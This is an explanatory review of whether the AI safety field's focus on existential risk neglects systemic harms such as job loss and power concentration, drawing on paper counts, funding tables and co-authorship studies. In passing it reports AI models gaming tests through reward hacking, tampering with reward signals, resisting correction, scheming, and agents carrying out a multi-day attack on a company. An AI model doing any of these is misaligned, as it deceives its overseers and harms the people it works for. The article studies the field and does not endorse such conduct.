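# Has the AI safety community's focus on existential risk neglected systemic harms and broader policy engagement?

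## What do "AI safety", "existential risk" and "systemic harm" mean, and who works on them?

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Much of it began in the early 2000s with a few writers and philosophers who feared that a very capable machine might destroy humanity, and that fear still motivates many of the field's researchers and private funders. Critics say it has led people in the field to study sudden catastrophe, neglect the slower damage that AI may do to jobs, news media and government, and talk mostly to a small circle of researchers, donors and officials.

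Part of the dispute is about words, because people use "AI safety" and "existential risk" in more than one sense. A complaint about "the AI safety community" can also refer to different groups of people.

### Existential, catastrophic and systemic

The term "existential risk" comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In one of Bostrom's examples, people build a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, and ask it to solve a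 mathematical problem. It converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

On this definition, permanence separates existential risks from other risks, whatever the death toll. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Existential disasters can be sudden or slow. He called sudden extinctions "bangs", and also listed "crunches", in which human life goes on with its potential permanently thwarted, and "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. The concept therefore included slow disasters from the start, well before anyone wrote about accumulative risk, the idea that many smaller harms could add up to an existential one.

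Catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe it as the risk of large-scale harm, and bioterrorism is one of their examples. If a group made and released a pathogen with an AI model's help, the attack might kill millions of people but leave humanity able to rebuild, which would make it catastrophic but not existential.

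Systemic harm arises from the spread of AI through institutions and can occur even if no single system fails. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and includes effects on labour markets and human autonomy in the last category. For example, if thousands of employers each adopt a system that works as its maker promised, school-leavers may find that the junior jobs in which people used to learn a trade have gone. Engineers could not solve this problem by repairing the system, since it already works as intended.

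However, "systemic" in a safety document does not cover every social harm. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright. The new one is meant to complement other assessments of these broader concerns, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel.

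Concentration of power can be both a systemic harm and an existential risk. If a few companies came to control the AI systems on which employers, newspapers and ministries depend, this would be a systemic harm as soon as it weakened competition or elections. If their control then became a worldwide regime that nobody could ever remove, it would also meet Bostrom's definition of existential risk. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference entry on a discussion site for safety researchers, lists permanent global totalitarianism beside human extinction. The chief difference is whether people could still undo the concentration of power. Since nobody can observe permanence in advance, two researchers may agree on every present fact about corporate power and still classify the problem differently.

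Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that researchers in AI ethics, the study of fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI in use, often apply "existential" to threats to the existence of particular people or communities. In Bostrom's grid, those would be personal or local terminal risks. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether a harm is existential even when they agree about how bad it is for its victims.

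### How much does "AI safety" cover?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two conceptions of AI safety. Under the Safety Conception, the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so a study of biased hiring software counts as much as a study of machines that escape human control. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many safety researchers would endorse the broad conception if asked, but speak and act according to the narrow one.

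Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw their evidence largely from the field's descriptions of itself. The Alignment Forum, for example, says it was created because powerful AI systems with the wrong goals may endanger civilisation. An influential research agenda from 2021 defines the field with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks", a phrase they take to mean roughly catastrophic risks. Definitions like these make bias, misinformation, privacy and economic harm marginal to the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this matters in practice because a discipline's boundaries affect which projects get money and which researchers legislators regard as experts.

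Quotations like these are good evidence of how prominent people describe AI safety, but weaker evidence of what researchers work on, since establishing that requires counting their work. Even the broadest definition of safety leaves out some of the critics' concerns because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede, questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction.

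### Who belongs to "the AI safety community"?

In its narrowest sense, "AI safety" refers to a network of people who share the goal of preventing catastrophe. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call this network an "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge. They found that it sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Its members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. Its founding ideas include effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future deserve the same moral weight as people alive today.

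The network has its own funders. In 2022 it received a large amount of money from the Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt. The best-known funder now is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups "navigating transformative AI". Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, which makes the article's criticism of the network more notable.

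"The community" can also mean the safety staff of AI companies, who often share the network's worries but answer to an employer. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects researchers were willing to start. If this one person's account of one company is typical, a company's silence on job losses may owe more to commercial caution than to a preoccupation with extinction. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the safety community's way of reasoning about catastrophe has shaped the frameworks in which leading developers set out their safety commitments, and that companies write these documents internally, without democratic deliberation or consultation with affected communities.

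Finally, the phrase can include every academic who publishes on making AI systems safe. Many of them study how to stop attackers from fooling an image classifier, or how to make a model reliable on unfamiliar data, and they may have no view on existential risk. However, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed or strongly agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of the same experts did not know specific concepts from the safety literature. The sample is small, but it suggests that concern about catastrophe extends well beyond the network, including to some researchers who have not read its work.

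Membership overlaps a good deal. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has a founder and several researchers who came from leading AI companies, and has hired former Coefficient Giving staff. According to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, a news overview from September 2026, most people now warning about AI come from AI companies, academia, or both.

The charge of neglect may still be true of only some of these groups. For example, the network's funders could spend almost all their money on preventing catastrophe while university researchers publish on a wide range of harms. The term "AI safety community" is clearest when it refers only to the network, and "AI safety research" when it refers to all published work on making AI systems safe, whatever its authors' motives.

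### Two communities and their quarrel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000 and wrote at length about machines that might improve themselves beyond human control. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller and, according to Transformer, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Effective altruists, who had begun with causes such as malaria nets and deworming, came to treat AI as one of their main concerns and supplied the field with recruits and grants. Most academics still regarded these ideas as fringe.

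A technical paper did much to change that. Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned a philosophical worry into questions that a machine-learning laboratory could work on. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when, for example, designers specify the wrong objective. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists the five problems on their agenda:

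- avoiding harmful side effects of a task;
- preventing "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted;
- supervising systems whose work people cannot check in full;
- letting a system explore without doing damage;
- keeping it reliable when conditions differ from those in training.

Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but set it aside as a different class of problem. This was an ordinary division of labour for a single paper, but critics object to the effects of a whole field dividing its work the same way.

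AI ethics developed in parallel with AI safety. Bristow and colleagues trace it to research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Two regular AI ethics conferences began in 2018, the one now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). The two research communities formed within a few years of each other, with separate conferences and reading lists, and later studies of co-authorship have measured how separate they are.

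The disagreement became a public quarrel in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who worked on existing harms replied that the letter overemphasized speculative risks. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

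Critics were suspicious of the company signatures. Timnit Gebru, who had left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models, objected that some of the people warning about AI had put billions of dollars into building it. Others argued that talk of future extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once, and named misinformation and systemic bias among the urgent ones. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes that year's research community as "highly fractured".

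Bristow and colleagues think the division into safety and ethics camps is largely a caricature, since many people fit neither and both sides support many of the same policies. But they identify two disagreements, one about facts and one about values. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider the probability of this negligible for the foreseeable future. Even if they agreed on the probability, they would still differ over whom to prioritize. Safety researchers lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers towards protecting those who carry the heaviest burdens now.

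Some critics went further and traced the safety community's ideas back to eugenics, an account that *Whose Safety?* adopts. Bristow and colleagues note that even the critics who proposed it are uncertain how many AI researchers hold the ideologies it describes. The origins of a movement's ideas, however unattractive, also don't show what its members study today.

### What exactly is the charge?

The criticism combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that safety researchers study too few kinds of harm, which a reader can check against what they publish and what their funders pay for. The second is that they address only one another and a few well-placed officials. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, says the field "is mostly talking to itself". The relevant evidence is who they collaborate with and their record of lobbying and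 campaigning. The third and most serious claim is that the focus on extinction damages other causes by taking money or attention that they would otherwise receive. This is also the hardest to prove, because it depends on what would have happened without that focus.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, the 2023 statement had a very narrow message, but newspapers around the world covered it. A field could also study only extinction without taking resources from anyone else.

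Defenders of the focus on existential risk mainly argue that large communities already work on biased software, lost privacy and lost jobs, so a small field does more good by studying dangers that few others study. If this is right, it justifies a narrow research focus but doesn't justify addressing only a few people.

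## What does AI safety research actually study?

Published research supports only part of the critics' claim that the AI safety community studies too few kinds of harm. Most safety papers at academic conferences are about making models reliable, predictable and hard to misuse. Few deal with extinction or mass death, and few examine how AI affects workers, news media or government. The private funders who worry about existential risk do concentrate on preventing catastrophe, and they are spending far more than they did two years ago.

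### Which risks do peer-reviewed papers cover?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the academic literature to see what kinds of risk it addresses. In November 2023 they searched the research databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers to find work that had not been peer reviewed. They found 2,783 papers and kept 383 after removing those that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

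They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. From most to least common, they are:

- noise and outliers, where a model makes mistakes because its data are corrupted or unusual;
- lack of monitoring, where nobody can see how a model reaches its answers or whether it violates privacy;
- system misspecification, where designers misunderstand what the system is supposed to do;
- lack of control enforcement, where a system's goals depart from what people want;
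- unsafe exploration, where a system does damage while learning by trial and error;
- adversarial attacks, where someone feeds a system misleading inputs or poisons its training data;
- non-stationary distributions, where conditions change and no longer resemble the training data;
- undesirable behaviour, where, for example, an agent tampers with its own reward signal or resists correction.

The last and smallest group contains the papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much wider than existential risk and continues a long tradition of safety engineering, since most of the problems it studies have counterparts in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They think equating safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who approach the field differently, and may lead people who doubt predictions of existential risk to oppose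 safety measures in general. They still consider existential risk an important subject.

The list is varied partly because of the search terms, which could pick up a paper about a "robust" image classifier by people who had never heard of the AI safety community. The review left out most preprints and everything on the community's web forums, such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It is therefore good evidence about AI safety research as a whole but weak evidence about the community. It also ends in 2023, just before the number of safety papers at major conferences rose sharply.

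Nearly all of the eight types are technical faults, and none is about job losses or corporate power. The review excluded papers that covered only one narrow use, which probably removed some studies of AI in hospitals or hiring. So the review counters the complaint that safety research is only about extinction, but doesn't settle whether the field neglects systemic harm.

### How often do safety papers mention catastrophe, or people?

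In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro examine more recent work. They mainly ask whether AI research addresses racism against Black people, but their data also show what safety researchers study. They collected 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model picked out likely safety and ethics papers from their titles and abstracts, and a second model coded these in more detail. Silva and Oduro dropped any paper in which safety or ethics was a side issue.

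They defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. On this definition, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers. The six-year total was 2,182. The table shows some of the safety papers' main topics and how many papers on each mention harm to people or social groups.

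| Main topic | Papers | Share mentioning harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 | 2% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 22% |
| Alignment training (training a model to do what people intend) | 398 | 17% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 8% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot fully check) | 113 | 5% |
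| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 26% |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | 13 | 46% |

Silva and Oduro attribute only 28 papers, or 1.3%, to catastrophic risk, which surprised them. They added up four topics: scheming and deception (14 papers); tests for dangerous capabilities (11); control, meaning ways to stop an untrustworthy model from doing damage (2); and biological risk (1). Each paper is counted only under its main topic, so a study that looks inside a model for signs of lying might count as interpretability instead. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, including the documents accompanying new models in which AI companies describe many of their tests for dangerous capabilities. The true share of research relevant to catastrophe is almost certainly higher than 1.3%, but these data are not enough to estimate how much higher.

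The abstracts of 37% of safety papers describe no harm at all. Only 11.3% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers, but the coding rules did not count general references to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk as harm to people. An abstract that warned only of human extinction would therefore be counted as mentioning no harm to people. The 11.3% figure is better evidence that safety papers overlook present social harms than that they overlook people altogether.

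Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. This is partly because papers on social bias in language models went into the ethics category unless they treated bias mainly as a safety problem with advanced models. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and also count papers across both categories, which makes the result depend less on the sorting rule. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language and training meant to make models less offensive, can harm speakers of African American English. People who build such filters may never learn about this harm if they read only safety papers.

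Silva and Oduro tested their labels by running a different language model on samples of the papers. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper was about safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper. Because most papers passed the second test, 85% is only moderately better than chance. One author then settled the disagreements. The totals are therefore less certain than the findings on race, where the labels matched more closely.

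The definition of safety matters more than these errors. *Mind the Gap!*, which compares safety and ethics papers from many of the same conferences, uses a broader definition that includes robustness and estimating a model's uncertainty. Silva and Oduro's method gave the safety label to only 27% of the papers that *Mind the Gap!* counts as safety research, and put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. Critics who want to show that safety research is about advanced AI can therefore find a reasonable definition that helps them, as can defenders who want to show that it is about everyday faults.

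### Why do so few papers name the danger?

These results are odd if fear of catastrophe drives the field. One likely explanation is that researchers' motives don't appear in their abstracts. Suppose a programmer asks a model to write code that passes a set of tests, and the model edits the tests instead, which is a form of reward hacking. Someone worried about extinction may study this because a far more capable machine could pursue the wrong goal in the same way, with much worse results. A software company may study it because customers want code that works. Either paper would probably report how often the model cheats and how to reduce the rate, and wouldn't need to mention extinction or identify a victim.

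*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* encouraged this style by setting out an agenda for machine-learning laboratories. If a paper on reward hacking counts as catastrophe research because its author wants to prevent catastrophe, the 1.3% figure is much too low. But many safety researchers may not have that motive. Silva and Oduro found that the most theoretical work, on the nature of rational agents, fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to under 1% in 2025, while work on red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training grew as companies released chatbots. The 2020 share is unreliable because there were only 34 papers that year. Still, the growth fits a simple commercial explanation, which is that people could trick or misuse companies' products and researchers studied how to fix them.

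Counts of abstracts cannot separate these explanations. To learn why people chose their topics, someone would have to ask them.

But researchers' motives matter less to the charge of neglect than either side tends to assume, because safety research can neglect systemic harms even if very little of it is about catastrophe. A paper on how to trick a chatbot doesn't measure whether the chatbot is replacing junior staff, whatever its author thinks about extinction. The field's methods also make this neglect more likely. About 94% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* use automated scores, while only about 1% study people and 0.8% draw on systems in use. Automated scores work well for finding out whether a model refuses a dangerous request, but they can't show what happens to a profession or a newspaper after thousands of people start using the model. Even if they stopped worrying about extinction,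 most safety researchers still wouldn't know how to study labour markets.

### What do companies study once people are using their products?

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for research on the risks of AI in everyday use. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. They used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly of models before release. Attention to bias declined, and university researchers did most of the remaining work on it.

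They also searched all the papers for keywords related to risky uses and behaviour, and divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The companies produced the equivalent of 8 papers on misinformation, 9 on medicine and 6 on behaviour such as persuasion and flattery, compared with 53, 53 and 16 from the universities. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots, although the chatbot companion company Character.AI already faced lawsuits over such harms.

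Together, these high-risk topics accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues treat this as evidence of severe neglect, but the percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Their data also give the proportion of papers on each topic that count as safety research. Those proportions imply roughly 110 safety papers on high-risk topics, or about 16% of the safety research in the sample. The neglect looks less extreme by this measure, though the estimate is rough because a paper that matches two topics counts twice.

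However, the keywords cover few of the systemic harms critics raise. They include "hiring", "marketing" and "disinformation", but nothing on unemployment or the concentration of power. The study also counts "reward-hacking" as a sign of research on real-world behaviour, even though its own classification puts reward hacking under alignment. Keywords alone don't show whether a paper on reward hacking is about today's users or a future superintelligence.

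Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps in research to both commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk, which they think led researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger. Commercial incentives seem to explain some of the gaps better. A company that finds its product addictive has an obvious reason not to publish the finding, even if nobody on its staff worries about extinction. Companies may also have studied these topics without publishing the results, since Strauss and colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind has held back research for competitive reasons. But universities, which have no such products to protect, also published little on these topics. This may be because companies hold the records of how people use their models and rarely share them with outsiders.

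The companies' safety policies are narrower than their research. According to Silva and Oduro, leading developers' policies on when to restrict a model mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most don't list discrimination as a reason for restricting a model. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Under NVIDIA's policy, cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" go to an ethics committee.

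Companies also pay for some outside research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund for work on the risks from misaligned AI. The fund's other backers include Anthropic and Microsoft.

### Where does the money for preventing catastrophe go?

Grants are better evidence of the AI safety community's own priorities, because its funders say openly what they want to prevent. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), the head of its work on these risks said it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, of which it had committed $352 million in August alone. Transformer reported a much lower total of $205 million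 since January 2024, perhaps because the two counts cover different grants. Coefficient Giving's public database omits some of its largest awards.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from the charitable funding platform Manifund, gives estimates for other funders as of 1 November 2026. Many of the amounts are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
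| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Catastrophic and existential risks |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia |
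| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Mainly existential risk from AI |

The rows overlap somewhat because money can pass through more than one organisation, and the donors overlap too. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, is also funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants. Jaan Tallinn is funding the rest, and his priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches.

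Coefficient Giving's choices have a particularly strong effect on nonprofits. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that will research how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Resolution explains in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs, and that Coefficient Giving will be its only funder at first. Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that might deceive their developers, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. FAR.AI, also a research nonprofit, has a wider range of supporters, but *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main ones.

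Coefficient Giving's open calls for proposals have the same focus. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was for projects that would help reduce catastrophic risks. In September, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a search for people to found ambitious safety organisations. Funding ranges from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and according to Manifund the programme automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

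There are exceptions. Coefficient Giving is giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and is adding programmes on the economics of AI. Longview has funded some research on the broader social effects of rapid AI progress, and the OpenAI Foundation is developing a separate programme on economic impacts. The clearest exception is Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for work on how advanced AI will affect health, jobs and policy in poorer countries. Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10–30 million on it, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is a substantial sum for researchers in those fields, but at most 3% of the $1 billion the funder expects to commit to AI safety that year.

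These amounts show what funders hope to prevent, which is not always what their grantees study. Redwood's chief scientist, for example, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone worried about loss of control would want to understand that incident, and so would any business that runs AI agents.

The conference paper counts also stop in 2025, and most of the new grant money came in 2026. Resolution and the organisations that Project Tailwind funds have barely begun to publish, so published safety research may focus more on catastrophe in a few years than it does now.

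## Does the safety community talk mainly to itself?

Safety researchers seldom write papers with people who study AI ethics, and most of their papers never mention that field. But ethics researchers mention safety research even less often, so publication data don't show that the safety community is unusually closed. Better evidence of insularity is that the community runs its own forums, funding and training, and that some of its members think it has become too insular.

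### How often do safety and ethics researchers write together?

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the division between the two fields in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They called a paper "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and "mixed" otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, by combining the scores of their papers.

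They then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join people in the same group. They report 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

The overall figure is higher than the figure for either group because a link between a safety author and an ethics author lowers both groups' figures but counts only once in the total. Suppose there are 100 such links. A figure of 73.5% for safety then requires about 277 links between safety authors, and 68.2% for ethics requires about 214 between ethics authors. That makes 491 links within a group out of 591, or 83.1%.

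| Links | Within the group | Homophily | Homophily if authors ignored the divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 491 of 591 | 83.1% | about 51% |
| Involving a safety author | 277 of 377 | 73.5% | about 38% |
| Involving an ethics author | 214 of 314 | 68.2% | about 29% |

The last column gives the figure expected if authors had the same number of links but chose their partners without regard to field. Both groups are far above that figure, ethics by 39 percentage points and safety by 35. So the two groups favour their own to a similar degree, and safety's higher figure mostly reflects its larger number of links.

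The calculation works only if every author it counts belongs to one side or the other. It also reproduces the overall figures that Roytburg and Miller report after removing the best-connected authors, so they evidently used two groups throughout. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors are mixed. If Roytburg and Miller had dropped the mixed authors, no links between the fields would remain, because any paper shared by a safety author and an ethics author would give at least one of them a keyword from the other list, making that author mixed. More likely, they assigned each mixed author to the side that author leaned towards, although they don't explain this step.

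Roytburg and Miller interpret 83.1% as the share of collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". If they assigned mixed authors to the side they lean toward, it is only the share between people who lean the same way, many of whom have published on both subjects. That would weaken the claim of isolation. However, authors can easily be counted as mixed, because the safety keywords include general words such as "testing" and "validation". Someone who mentions validation in a study of biased hiring could qualify without knowing anything about AI safety.

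Some of the homophily also comes from the method. If two people write a paper on racial bias together, the paper links them and makes both more likely to be labelled as ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling also breaks this connection between papers and labels, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from researchers' choice of co-authors.

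They also conclude that contact between the fields depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers with ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% of these chains pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. (The abstract gives this as 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.) When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. A few prolific people lie on most of the shortest chains between researchers in this network, whatever their fields, so the concentration reveals little about a divide between safety and ethics.

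The lengths of these chains are better evidence of a divide. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But ethics researchers are less closely connected to each other than safety researchers are, with 15.0% of ethics pairs connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics.

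### Do the two fields discuss each other's work?

Researchers can learn from people they never write with. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose earlier review sorted safety papers into eight types of risk, have since studied how papers in AI safety and AI ethics treat each other's field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses the 1,775 papers from the FAccT and AIES conferences since 2018 as the ethics literature. Its 1,780 safety papers combine the collection from the earlier review with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The safety papers include preprints, so they represent the AI safety community more closely than a sample drawn only from conferences would.

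They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it discusses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it brings the two fields' concerns together). Classifying each score as high (3 or 4) or low (1 or 2) gives four modes of engagement. The table covers the 3,536 papers whose full text they could obtain.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
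|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Some argue that fears of losing control presume abilities that real systems often lack. Safety papers are about twice as likely as ethics papers to coexist or to bridge. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe coexistence as polite acknowledgement without real contact, which would make it a weak form of openness. But they also count a paper as coexisting if it argues that a problem belongs to both fields and cites the other only in passing, so some of the 72 papers in this group may be more open than the label suggests.

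The 95.4% share of papers classed as disengaged is weaker evidence of insularity than it seems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores show only whether a paper discusses them. Someone who studies how corrupted images confuse a classifier has no particular reason to discuss fairness or extinction. About 20% of the disengaged papers deal with robustness and resistance to attack, while none of the bridging or confrontational papers do. Specialised papers in most sciences seldom discuss a neighbouring field, so it is hard to know whether 95% is high without a comparison with other fields.

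The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all those the model had first placed in the three rare groups. Their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures aren't independent. They checked only 100 disengaged papers. If the model misplaced even 2% of all disengaged papers, it missed about 67, more than it placed in either bridging or confrontation.

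A simpler count avoids some of these problems. About 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics, and 75% of ethics papers never refer to AI safety.

Papers that engage with both fields often discuss whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of bridging papers and 31% of confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. The bridging papers typically apply a safety method to an ethical question, for example by training a model on people's preferences and considering whose preferences should count. The confrontational papers express doubt that conflicting values can be combined into a single training target. The two fields also work on many of the same technical problems, such as explaining a model's decisions and making benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, without citing each other.

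### What do the community's own members say?

Some of the sharpest complaints about insularity come from inside. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. When McLean asked what mistakes the community had made, eight said it was too insular, though they had different things in mind:

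- Two said that many safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss ethicists' concerns about racism, sexism and concentrated power, on the grounds that extinction mattered infinitely more.
- Two wanted more contact with universities, because work posted only on forums gets less peer review.
- Two thought that the field's computer scientists and mathematicians undervalued other disciplines.
- Two objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, which they thought put newcomers off.

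Gillian Hadfield gave an example of what researchers miss when they don't consult social scientists. She argued that norms come from how people behave towards one another and change as that behaviour changes. During the pandemic, for example, signs telling people to wear masks stayed up long after everyone knew the rule had lapsed. Engineers often assume that everyone agrees on a list of "human values" and that the hard part is getting a machine to follow it. If Hadfield is right, a researcher could solve that technical problem and still train the machine to follow the wrong thing.

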